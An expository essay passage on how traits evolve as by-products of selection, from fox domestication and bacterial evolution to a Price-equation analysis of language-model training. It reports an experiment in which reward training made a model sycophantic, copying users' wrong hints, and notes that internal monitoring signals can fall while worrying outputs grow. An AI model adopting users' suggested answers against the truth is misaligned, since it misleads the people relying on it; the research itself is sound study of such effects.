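The calculation for one generation is the same whether linkage or pleiotropy produces the covariance, but the results over many generations can differ greatly. If the covariance of 0.6 comes entirely from chance associations between genes on different chromosomes, random mating halves those associations every generation. The second trait then gains 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, and never reaches a total of 0.6. If a shared mechanism produces the covariance and stays in place, the second trait gains 0.3 every generation and has moved by 3 after ten. Associations between neighbouring genes decay, but more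 slowly than those between genes on different chromosomes. When recombination separates two genes 1 per cent of the time, half of their association remains after 69 generations. These figures are idealised, because selection itself gradually changes *G*.

### Necessity, chance and decay

Some by-products follow from geometry. A snail that winds its shell loosely around an axis leaves a hollow down the middle, and Gould, in his 1997 defence of the term "spandrel", noted that a few species keep their eggs there. This connection is stronger than pleiotropy because no mutation can produce a loosely wound shell without the hollow, whereas wheat can become short in another way. Structural necessity is therefore also the route most open to Olson's objection that the by-product may not be a separate trait. In training, a model that learns to write out more steps of the same length necessarily produces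 longer completions.

*Drift* can spread a trait that has no connection to a selected one. Each generation inherits its genes from a limited number of parents, and by luck some versions of a gene are more common among those parents than in the whole population. These chance changes accumulate faster in smaller populations. By a standard formula that Maynard Smith and Haigh use, drift removes half of a population's neutral genetic variation in about 1.4*N* generations, where *N* is the effective number of breeding individuals. If *N* is 50, that is about 70 generations.

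The geneticist Peter Buri demonstrated drift in the 1950s with 107 populations of fruit flies, each restarted every generation from 16 flies. All began with two versions of an eye-colour gene in equal numbers. After 19 generations, more than half of the populations had lost one version, and the two were lost about equally often. Selection for one version would have made it more common in most of the populations.

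When biologists have only one population to study, they can look at the rest of the genome. A shortage of founders or parents reduces variety everywhere, whereas hitchhiking reduces it mainly near the selected gene. Wright and colleagues checked this way whether the lethal gene at Copperopolis had simply been common among the mine's first plants. At sites elsewhere in the genome, they found an average of 15.1 versions in the mine plants and 15.5 in plants from outside, so there was no sign of a shortage. Near the two genes, they found 5.5 versions in the mine and 10.1 outside, which points to selection. In training, the counterpart of drift is a habit that grows because of which completions the model happened to sample. Such a habit grows in some runs and shrinks in others that differ only in their random numbers.

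Traits can also disappear without any selection against them. Selection removes mutations that damage a useful trait, but once the trait stops being useful, those mutations are harmless and can spread by drift. Vestiges often form this way. In common monkeyflowers, a gene needed for photosynthesis was duplicated, and the original copy has since fallen silent. Zuellig and Sweigart (2018), in *Gene duplicates cause hybrid lethality between sympatric species of Mimulus*, discovered this through crosses with a related species that has only the original. One in sixteen second-generation hybrids inherits two silent originals and no duplicate, so it can't make chlorophyll and soon dies as a seedling.

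Zuellig and Sweigart think neutral processes may have been at work here. Neutral decay should begin only after the function has become unnecessary, and should damage the gene differently in different lineages. If the organ had become a burden, selection would remove it faster and more uniformly. Similarly, in training, updates made for other reasons can damage an ability that the current problems never require, without any loss of reward.

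### The farm foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, and bred from the foxes that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. Within ten generations, he had foxes that craved human attention. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and continued it after he died, described the changes in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, turned-up tails or white patches. They bred over a longer season, and observers later reported shorter, wider faces. *Being a Dog* adds that the tame foxes had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

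Darwin had noticed a similar set of traits in domestic animals generally, and biologists now call it the *domestication syndrome*. Belyaev designed the experiment to find out whether selection for tameness produces it. He concluded that it does, because such selection alters the regulation of several systems in the body at once. This would be a form of pleiotropy.

A later hypothesis is that these traits share a mechanism in the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo. These cells move through the body and give rise to pigment cells, much of the face, and the part of the adrenal glands that releases adrenaline. If selection for calm animals favours a slightly weaker neural crest, it might also produce smaller jaws and patches of unpigmented skin.

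*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes' ancestry to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for their fur since the 1880s. A dealer there supplied 65 pairs to found the Russian industry in 1928. Photographs from 1922 show people feeding and holding Canadian farm foxes. Some Canadian foxes already had white patches, which the farmers bred for, and a few had floppy ears. So the popular story that wild foxes turned into something like dogs within ten generations is wrong.

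Lord and colleagues count a trait as part of the syndrome only if it appeared or spread quickly when selection for tameness began, is more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones, and is more likely to occur in tamer individuals. They found no trait that met all three conditions. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 and 1 per cent. Ears that stayed floppy beyond three weeks of age, perhaps the most famous side effect, occurred in only 0.23 per cent of selected foxes and 0.17 per cent of unselected ones. Nobody had reported whether any of these differences were statistically significant, or whether the tamest foxes were the most likely to have patches.

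Selection for tameness may still have had side effects, despite the Canadian history. White patches already existed, but something made them about twelve times as common in one group as in the other. Hitchhiking could be the cause, since it always works on versions of genes that already exist. Drift is a serious alternative, since both groups were small and their ancestors had passed through at least three bottlenecks. The experimenters may also have unknowingly preferred foxes that looked like dogs, in which case they were selecting *for* patches and the patches weren't a by-product. Several separate lines of foxes, all selected in the same way, would have helped to rule out drift, though not a preference shared by the people who chose the animals.

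The longer breeding season has a simpler explanation. Stress suppresses breeding in captivity, so calmer foxes can breed for longer. An early report from the experiment supports this, because foxes that grew more fearful with age also stopped breeding early.

The skulls are harder to interpret. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared wild foxes with selected and unselected farm foxes. All three groups differed, but the two farm groups differed more from the wild foxes than from each other. The samples were small, but the results suggest that much of the change in skull shape came before Belyaev began his experiment, and some may have come afterwards.

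Two replies appeared in 2020. Zeder's *Straw Foxes* objected that the evaluation of the syndrome was inadequate. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but called the three conditions too restrictive. This second objection has some merit. If every selected fox had white patches, comparing the tamer ones with the less tame would reveal no association, even if one gene caused both traits. But only 12 per cent had patches, so the comparison was possible and would have been informative.

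The same reply argued that almost all domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that many of these comparisons use the wrong wild animal. One study, for example, compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from early domestic horses. Lord and colleagues also cited a large study of dogs that did not find the expected association between body form and behaviour.

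Biologists still disagree about whether the neural crest explains the domestication syndrome. *The taming of the neural crest*, a 2016 review, found that most domestic mammals have only some of the syndrome's traits. A 2023 paper, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, attributes the syndrome to disrupted reproduction instead. *The domestication of the larynx* (2024) favours the neural crest, and cites an experiment on wild-caught rats in which selection for tameness alone also changed other behaviour, hormones and brain chemistry. Those changes may be part of what makes a rat tame, so they are weaker evidence for the syndrome than a change in coat colour would be. According to genetic mapping cited by Lord and colleagues, rats bred for tameness inherit white spots and reduced fear separately.

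Soubki and colleagues present the foxes as a parallel to reinforcement learning and list the side effects, but they don't mention the fur farms. Including the farms makes the parallel closer, because a language model also starts reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining.

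## How biologists test whether a trait is an adaptation

The most direct test of whether selection favours a trait is to alter that trait alone and see whether the animal does better or worse. Belyaev couldn't do this, because he couldn't give a fox floppy ears and leave the rest of the animal unchanged. A widowbird's tail is one of the few traits that allow this test.

### Changing one trait

Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long. Darwin thought that such ornaments evolve because females prefer them. But finding that males with longer tails have more mates wouldn't prove him right. As Svensson (2023) points out in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, males in good condition might grow longer tails and also win more mates, even if females ignored tails.

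Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, avoided this problem by altering the males' tails experimentally. He divided 36 males into four groups of nine. He cut the tails of one group to about 14 centimetres and glued the removed feathers onto the tails of a second group, lengthening them by about 25 centimetres. To control for any effects of handling, he cut the tails of a third group and glued them back at their original length. He left the fourth group's tails unaltered.

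Andersson then counted the nests with eggs or young in each male's territory. According to Stanford University's *Sexual Selection*, the males had not differed significantly in mating success before the experiment. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests, ahead of both control groups, and those with shortened tails gained the fewest. Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Andersson 1982* (2017) calls the result arguably the first experimental support for Darwin's theory of sexual selection.

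Andersson decided which males had long tails, so the males' condition can't explain the result. In Sober's terms, there was selection for tail length that season. The nest counts alone don't show whether long tails attracted females or discouraged rival males, or how much a long tail reduces a male's chance of survival. The experiment also measured only a present advantage, and on Williams's definition the tail is an adaptation only if that same advantage caused it to become long. The experiment doesn't test this, but it is likely, since nobody has a better explanation for such an awkward tail.

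### Measuring selection on several traits at once

Biologists can't alter some traits experimentally. They can't attach a longer wing to an insect, for example. In 1983, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a statistical method for measuring selection on such traits, partly in answer to Gould and Lewontin. They described measurements of selection as "the best alternative to the fabrication of adaptive scenarios" (quoted in Svensson).

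The method needs a measurement of each trait in each individual, together with the individual's relative fitness, which is its survival or number of offspring divided by the population average. The *selection differential* of a trait is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. It equals the change that selection makes to the trait's average within a generation, before any breeding. This change includes whatever selection on other traits contributes. To remove that contribution, Lande and Arnold used multiple regression on all the measured traits, which gives the selection gradients β of the breeder's equation. If *s* lists the differentials and *P* contains the variances and covariances of the measured traits, then

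$$\beta = P^{-1}s$$

Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.6, and biologists measure differentials of 0.5 and 0.3. The gradient for the first trait is (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.5, and the gradient for the second is (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0. Selection acted only on the first trait, even though both averages rose. The second rose because individuals with a high value of the first trait tend to have a high value of the second.

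*Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) describes one of Lande and Arnold's own examples. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 bugs of one species from the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 alive and 55 dead. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes, but the difference was not significant. However, the selection gradient for thorax size was strongly positive (0.58, standard error 0.19), which means that bugs with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive when the other measurements were held constant.

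Correlations between the traits explain the contradiction. Selection strongly favoured shorter wings (a gradient of −0.74), and bugs with large thoraxes usually had long wings (a correlation of 0.71). Direct selection raised average thorax size by 0.58 standard deviations, but selection on wings lowered it by 0.71 × 0.74 = 0.53. Selection on the two other traits in the analysis lowered it by about another 0.12, which left the small net decrease. Someone who had measured only thoraxes would have concluded that their size made no difference.

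Regression can correct only for measured traits. If the biologists in the two-trait example had measured only the second trait, they would have found a gradient of 0.3 instead of zero and could not have detected the error from their data. Unmeasured condition often causes this error, as in the widowbirds. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* notes that beak length in Darwin's finches may have increased only because it was correlated with selected traits, but that unmeasured traits could also be responsible.

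Another way to measure selection is to estimate how much of a trait's genetic variation covaries with fitness. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) explain that this estimate includes the influence of unmeasured traits, but can't separate direct from indirect selection. Selection gradients separate the two, but only among the measured traits.

Alan Grafen, a biologist who studies adaptation, objected in 1988 on different grounds. He argued that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know why a trait evolved, such as the big antlers of red deer, regardless of how selection acts on it now. If selection has already brought a trait to its best value, small changes to it barely affect fitness, so its gradient is close to zero. Svensson replies that individuals far from the best value should still do worse, a pattern called *stabilising selection*,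 which the method can also measure.

This reply is fair in principle, but McGuigan (2011) notes that individuals with extreme values of a trait are likely to carry more mutations, which can harm them in unrelated ways. They then do worse than average individuals even if the trait itself makes no difference. Grafen preferred experiments that alter the trait, and for traits that can be altered he was probably right.

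### Predicting the best design

If a trait is an adaptation for some task, biologists can sometimes calculate which form of the trait would do the task best and compare it with what the real animal has. Geoffrey Parker's work on yellow dung flies in the 1970s is the textbook example. Males wait around fresh cowpats for females. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. A male who stops earlier can start looking for another female sooner.

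Let *g(t)* be the share of eggs a male fertilises by copulating for *t* minutes, and *T* the time he spends finding each female and guarding her while she lays. His rate of success is

$$\frac{g(t)}{T+t}$$

and he should stop when another minute would add less than this average rate. Parker measured how fertilisation rose with time and found that searching and guarding took about 156 minutes. From these measurements he predicted copulations of 41 minutes, and the real ones lasted about 36.

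The prediction is impressively close, given that it didn't use the observed duration. But a male's rate of success changes little near the optimum. Suppose that *g* rises exponentially towards its maximum, at the speed that makes 41 minutes the best duration. Stopping at 36 minutes then lowers the rate by only about half a per cent, and any duration from 34 to 49 minutes comes within 1 per cent of the best rate. The five-minute difference is therefore weak evidence against the model. For the same reason, selection would have done little to keep flies at exactly 41 minutes.

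Fig wasps give a stricter test, because the theory predicts a different value for each situation. Females lay their eggs inside a fig, and the young mate there before the daughters fly away. If one mother's offspring are alone in the fig, her sons compete only with each other, so she needs just enough of them to mate with her daughters. When *n* mothers share a fig and lay equal numbers of eggs, the best proportion of sons works out at

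$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This gives 25 per cent for two mothers, 37.5 per cent for four and nearly half for a large number. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, which lowers these figures slightly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, Herre, Machado and West showed that fig wasps support the theory qualitatively but seldom match its numbers. They argued that nobody can interpret such a mismatch without testing the model's assumptions, such as which wasps compete for mates.

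Whether the prediction about the wasps succeeded depends on the standard. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) require a prediction to match the measurements to within sampling error, so a trend in the right direction is not enough. They also require individuals to follow the prediction, because a population can have the right average while most of its members miss the optimum.

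In *Testing Adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (2017) call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to know what selection contributed. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik argues that biologists seldom use optimality models to claim that selection was the only important influence. More often they claim that the model represents selection's role accurately. Parker's model may well do that for dung flies, even if something else accounts for the five-minute difference.

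But a failed prediction doesn't show that a trait is a by-product. The animal may be solving a different problem from the one in the model, or its population may lack the genetic variation needed to reach the optimum.

### Comparing species

Biologists can also check whether a trait has evolved repeatedly in the circumstances where it should be useful. A male chimpanzee's testes weigh about 120 grams and a male gorilla's about 30 grams, although the gorilla is several times heavier. Female chimpanzees mate with many males in quick succession, so a male who produces more sperm has a better chance of fathering the young. A male gorilla is usually the only one who mates with the females in his group. In 1981 Alexander Harcourt and colleagues compared 33 primate species and found that testes are generally larger for a given body size in species whose females mate with several males.

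The number 33 exaggerates the evidence, because related species may have inherited both large testes and their mating system from the same ancestor. Joseph Felsenstein described an extreme version in 1985. In his example, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits vary independently within each group, but the ancestor of one group happened to be high in both and the ancestor of the other low in both. A graph of all 40 species shows a strong correlation, though it reflects only one evolutionary split.

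Felsenstein's remedy was to compare differences between species instead of the species themselves. The biologist calculates the difference between two sister species in each trait, estimates their common ancestor's values, and repeats the procedure further down the family tree. Forty species yield 39 such differences, called *independent contrasts*. Species that separated long ago have had more time to diverge, so each difference is divided by the square root of the total branch length between the pair. A difference of 6 units across a total branch length of 4 becomes 3, while the same difference across a length of 9 becomes 2. In Felsenstein's imaginary case, 38 of the 39 contrasts show no association between the traits, and the false correlation disappears. The pattern in primate testes still held when Harcourt and others later accounted for ancestry.

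The correction removes only one source of false correlations. If large testes and promiscuous mating both accompany some third trait in many lineages, the contrasts will still be correlated. The method also helps little with a trait that evolved only once.

### Repeating evolution in the laboratory

Biologists can restart the evolution of bacteria from the same ancestor as often as they like. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from two almost identical strains. Every day, his laboratory transfers a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid in which glucose is the only sugar. *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli following long-term evolution* reports that the bacteria became about 70 per cent fitter than their ancestor over 20,000 generations.

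In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski found widespread losses in the bacteria's ability to use foods other than glucose. These losses could have arisen in two ways. The mutations that improved growth on glucose might have directly damaged other abilities, which is a *trade-off* and a case of pleiotropy. Or mutations might have accumulated in genes that the bacteria no longer needed.

Cooper and Lenski had three ways to tell trade-offs from accumulated damage. Losses from trade-offs should appear early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, whereas losses from accumulated damage should build up steadily. Trade-offs should also cause similar losses across populations that adapted in similar ways. Finally, four of the twelve populations had lost part of their machinery for repairing DNA. These "mutators" can mutate about a hundred times as fast as the others, so they should have lost far more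 if accumulated damage were the cause. The losses came early and recurred across populations, and the mutators had only slightly more of them, a difference that was not significant. Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were the main cause.

In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) reached the opposite conclusion about the same bacteria. Cooper and Lenski had measured respiration with a dye in unshaken plates. When Leiby and Marx repeated this test, it showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had certainly improved. So they measured growth directly, in shaken liquid like that of the original experiment.

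| Combinations of strain and food | Faster growth than the ancestor | Slower growth than the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| All strains, 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All strains, 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Non-mutators, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

Growth on other foods had improved more often than it had worsened at 20,000 generations, when trade-offs should already have reduced it. By 50,000 generations losses outnumbered gains, but the mutators accounted for the change. Leiby and Marx had chosen mainly foods on which the earlier study found losses, so their choice of foods is unlikely to explain the gains.

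The researchers tested the explanation by lowering the temperature. Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and a cooler environment should partly compensate. At 30°C instead of the usual 37°C, the 50,000-generation mutators improved relative to the ancestor in 98 cases and got worse in 37. The other strains split almost evenly, 56 to 57. Mutators from generation 20,000 showed no such benefit, so the repair defect itself wasn't the cause.

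I find no easy way to rescue the original conclusion as a general one, though some trade-offs remain.

 

All twelve *E. coli* populations lost the ability to use ribose early on. Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, traced the loss to an unusually high mutation rate in the ribose genes, a small advantage to losing them, and hitchhiking with more useful mutations. A change can occur in every population without being entirely due to selection for it, because some mutations happen more often than others. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, still attributes most of the early changes to side effects of selection, but these side effects now include gains as well as losses.

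The most consistent gain was in growth on acetate, which the experimenters hadn't supplied. *E. coli* excretes acetate while it feeds on glucose, so the bacteria had probably been living partly on their own waste. Their improved growth on acetate may therefore be an adaptation to that food rather than a by-product of selection for growth on glucose.

### Taking the genes apart

Genetic studies can establish whether traits that changed together could have changed separately. Deer mice in the Sand Hills of Nebraska, which formed only about 10,000 years ago, are paler than their relatives on the dark soil nearby. Their pale fur presumably hides them from owls and other predators. Catherine Linnen and colleagues studied the genetics of the pale coat in 2013. Much of the color difference comes from a single gene, *Agouti*, which makes it easy to treat the coat as one trait with one cause.

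The coat consists of at least five traits: the hue and the brightness of the back, the colour of the belly, the position of the boundary between back and belly, and the stripe on the tail. *Protein ensembles link genotype to phenotype* reports that each trait shows signs of selection and is associated with its own set of variants, except that one small deletion is associated with both belly colour and the tail stripe. The mice therefore did not get pale bellies merely because selection favoured pale backs. Because of the shared deletion, however, belly colour or the tail stripe could still be a by-product of selection on the other.

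Signs of selection in DNA don't show which of a variant's effects selection favoured. A variant that lightens fur may also have another effect, and that may be the one that helped. To call a variant adaptive with confidence, biologists need to show that it changes the trait, that this change affects survival or breeding, and that the variant spreads for this reason.

An experiment with sticklebacks shows why the last step matters. Marine sticklebacks have bony plates along their sides, and populations that move into fresh water repeatedly evolve fewer plates through the same variant of one gene. Biologists put marine fish that carried both the low-plate and full-plate variants into four freshwater ponds. They expected the low-plate variant to spread because fish with less armour grow faster. The variant became rarer while the young fish's plates were still forming, then spread once the plates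 had formed. Since the early decline happened before the fish had finished plates, the gene, or one close to it, must affect something besides armour.

Genome scans can also miss selection. *On the Prospect of Identifying Adaptive Loci in Recently Bottlenecked Populations* compares the Sand Hills mice with pale beach mice in Florida, whose numbers had fallen similarly. The same method found strong signs of selection at the colour gene in Nebraska but not in Florida, even though biologists have good independent evidence that selection favours pale fur on beaches.

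### Drift, selection and the human chin

For traits that evolved long ago, biologists can use Lande's equation to calculate what selection would have produced the observed change. Holsinger describes how Arnold did this for garter snakes in California. Inland snakes have about 16 more vertebrae in the body and 10 more in the tail than coastal ones. Arnold estimated the genetic covariance of the two counts from about 1,000 young of 100 mothers. On his figures, direct selection accounts for 91 per cent of the difference in the body but only 51 per cent of the difference in the tail, and the other 49 per cent came from selection on the number of body vertebrae.

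This calculation assumes that selection caused the differences. But populations also drift apart by chance, and the equation also gives a selection gradient for chance differences, so it is better to test for drift first.

von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, did so for a trait found in no other living primate. People have suggested that the chin strengthens the jaw for chewing, resists the pull of the tongue in speech, or attracts mates. Others think it was left behind when the teeth and the face above it shrank. The team took 46 measurements from each of 532 skulls with their jaws, which came from 15 species and subspecies of apes, humans included. They used a family tree based on DNA to estimate the measurements of the common ancestors, then calculated for every branch

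$$\frac{N_e}{t}\,(z_i-z_j)^{\mathsf T}\,W^{-1}(z_i-z_j)$$

Here *zᵢ* − *zⱼ* lists the differences between ancestor and descendant, *W* contains the variances and covariances within species, *Nₑ* is the effective population size and *t* is the number of generations. More time and smaller populations allow more drift, so a given difference is less surprising. With 46 measurements, drift alone should give a value of about 46 on average, and a value above 63 only about one time in twenty. The branch from the common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans scored 120, and between 94 and 154 over the plausible range of population sizes. Most other branches scored well below 46, which suggests selection had kept those skulls from changing.

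The team then calculated selection gradients for the human branch. Of the nine measurements that describe the front of the jaw, where the chin is, three had changed in the direction that selection favoured, three had no significant gradient, and three had changed against the direction of selection. For instance, the distance from a ridge behind the front of the jaw to the jaw's lower edge shrank by about 10 per cent, although the gradient favoured an increase. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues conclude that the chin is largely a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and for changes in the skull associated with upright walking.

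The three measurements that changed against selection are the best evidence for this. If the gradients are right, only selection on correlated traits can have moved those measurements. The three without a significant gradient are much weaker evidence. For the distance from the front teeth to a small hole in the side of the jaw, the estimated gradient was 47, with a 95 per cent interval from −101 to 195. That interval includes zero, but it also includes gradients larger than some that the team counted as significant.

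The test rejected drift only for the skull and jaw as a whole, so parts of the chin may still have changed by drift. The team also left out the most forward point of the human chin, because they could compare humans with other apes only at points that all apes have. They acknowledge that a more local set of measurements would describe the chin better. The study makes a good case that much of the front of the jaw changed through its connections with other parts, but its case is less certain for the projecting chin itself.

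### Showing that a trait is a by-product

A negative result from one of these methods is weak evidence for a by-product if the study could not easily have detected selection. In the storm study of 94 bugs, the standard errors of the selection gradients were between 0.15 and 0.19. Svensson reports an average gradient of 0.16 across thousands of published estimates, and perhaps as little as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. A study of 94 bugs would therefore usually miss selection of average strength.

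A larger study could show more precisely that current selection on a trait is close to zero, but the trait may still be a vestige or a product of drift. The same limitation applies when a genome scan finds no sign of selection, an optimality model fits badly, or a test fails to rule out drift.

Regression can provide part of the evidence that selection on one trait changed another. The second trait needs a selection differential clearly above zero and a selection gradient close to zero, and the two traits must share enough genetic variation to explain the response in the next generation. The chin study has evidence of this kind, but it had to infer past selection from the outcome and use covariances within living species in place of genetic covariances. Comparisons across species can add support if the two traits have changed together in many separate lineages, but they can't show which trait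 selection favoured.

A better test is an experiment in which a breeder selects for one trait in several lines, keeps unselected lines for comparison, and checks whether a second trait changes in every selected line. The breeder can then alter the second trait alone, as Andersson altered tails, to test whether it contributes to success. If it doesn't, but still changes whenever the breeder selects for the first trait, it is a by-product under those conditions. Finding out whether a shared gene is responsible requires changing the gene. Leiby and Marx conclude that only isolating individual mutations could show for certain which of their bacteria's losses were side effects of growing better on glucose.

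## Measuring untargeted change with the Price equation

Lande and Arnold measured selection through the covariance between a trait and relative fitness. George Price had already used the same covariance in an equation in 1970. The Price equation divides the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to change in the trait itself. The equation is not specific to living things, and in 2026 Soubki and colleagues derived a version for language models. Researchers can use it to track how a trait that the reward does not measure changes from one update to the next.

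### Deriving the equation for training

The population consists of pairs, each made up of a prompt *x* and a completion *a*. At step *t* of training, a pair has the probability Pr*ₜ*(*x*, *a*), which is the chance of drawing that prompt multiplied by the chance that the model responds with that completion. The pair's score for the trait is *sₜ*, and the average score over all pairs is the trait's level, *Tₜ*. An update changes the probabilities, and the *weight* of a pair is its new probability divided by its old one:

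$$\omega_t(x,a)=\frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

A pair whose probability grows by a fifth has a weight of 1.2. When each pair counts in proportion to its old probability, the average weight is 1, because the old and new probabilities each add up to 1.

To get the new level of the trait, multiply each pair's new score by its weight and average over the old probabilities. If Δ*sₜ* is the change in a pair's score, the new score is *sₜ* + Δ*sₜ*, so

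$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_t]-\mathbb{E}[s_t]+\mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

Since the weights average 1, the difference between E[*ωₜsₜ*] and E[*sₜ*] is the covariance of weight and score. This gives the Price equation:

$$\Delta T_t=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t,s_t)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has eight equally probable completions, four of them right. Three of the right ones and one of the wrong ones contain the word "wait", so the level of this trait is 4/8 = 0.50. An update then gives every right completion a weight of 1.2 and every wrong one a weight of 0.8. The new level is (3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.55. The mean weight is 1, so the covariance between weight and trait is 0.55 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which accounts for the whole rise.

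The transmission term is zero here because the score depends only on the text, and a completion that contains "wait" still contains it after the update. A score based on the model's internal activity can change, because the updated model may process the same text differently. Suppose the trait is an internal signal with a strength of 1 in those four completions and 0 in the others, and the update weakens it from 1 to 0.9. The covariance is still 0.05, but the transmission term is −0.1 × (3 × 1.2 + 0.8) / 8 = −0.055. The average falls to 0.495, even though completions with the signal have become more common.

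Training also changes a model's confidence in a fixed piece of its own output. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mathematics model trained with GRPO came to assign higher probabilities to both its right and its wrong answers, with a smaller gap between them. If the trait is the logarithm of a completion's probability, the transmission term equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence is never negative, so every update that changes the policy raises average confidence through transmission, whatever the reward, although a negative covariance can outweigh the increase.

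### From a table of probabilities to a network

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy simple enough to calculate exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. They gave each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs a random hidden quality, and higher quality made a reward more likely. Each pair also had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. They varied how common the trait was and how it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates in each setting. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, while the reward changed in the same way in every setting.

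This trait is a by-product in the strict sense, because adding it to an action or removing it would not change the chance of reward. The summed covariances matched the trait's path exactly, which is guaranteed in a table where every probability is known. For a language model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples. In the table, using 64 or more samples per update kept the final error to about 0.005, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

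In a real model, the team studied sycophancy, defined here as a tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. Only the right answer earned a reward. The team ran each condition three times, for 100 updates per run, with 16 new questions per update and eight completions per question.

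They measured hint-following on 512 other questions, giving each question two different wrong hints in turn. The measure is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With less reliable hints, or none, the measure ended near zero. The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

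The remaining experiment followed traits inside a model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Soubki and colleagues used one with 32,768 features on a middle layer of a two-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They scored each completion on a feature by taking the feature's highest activation across the completion's tokens. Before training, they picked 15 features: the five most positively correlated with right answers (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five most negatively correlated (about −0.37 to −0.40) and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero.

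Over 20 updates, the features that had correlated with right answers generally became more active, those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active, and the others mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of right answers in training kept rising, from 16 to 63 per cent over the run. For the ten correlated features, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

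The team then repeated the experiment with every layer free to change. The average size of the transmission term was now 55 per cent of the observed change for the five positively correlated features and 2 per cent for the five negatively correlated ones. One of the positively correlated features behaved like the weakened signal in the worked example. Over the first three updates its average level fell by about 0.05 in all three runs, because selection added about 0.10 while transmission took away about 0.15. The initial estimates for these updates were unreliable because the policy had moved so far that 512 completions carried only as much information as 6 to 12 normally would. Fresh samples from both versions of the model confirmed that selection and transmission had opposite signs.

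That result matters for anyone who monitors a model with a fixed internal signal. If the signal falls, the model might be producing fewer worrying completions, or it might be producing more of them but representing them differently.

### What the covariance leaves unexplained

The researchers could calculate the covariance only after each update, because each weight requires the updated model's probabilities. The close match between estimated and measured change is therefore not a successful prediction. The equation is a mathematical identity, so only sampling error can make the two values differ. A correlation of 0.98 shows that 512 samples per update were enough for an accurate estimate, but it doesn't test a theory about why the features changed.

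Suppose that coin tosses, rather than a check of the answers, had happened to reward the same four completions in the worked example. The weights, the covariance of 0.05 and the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 would all be the same. The whole rise would count as "selection" in the equation, although only luck connected the word "wait" with reward. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, notes more generally that chance can inflate the covariance.

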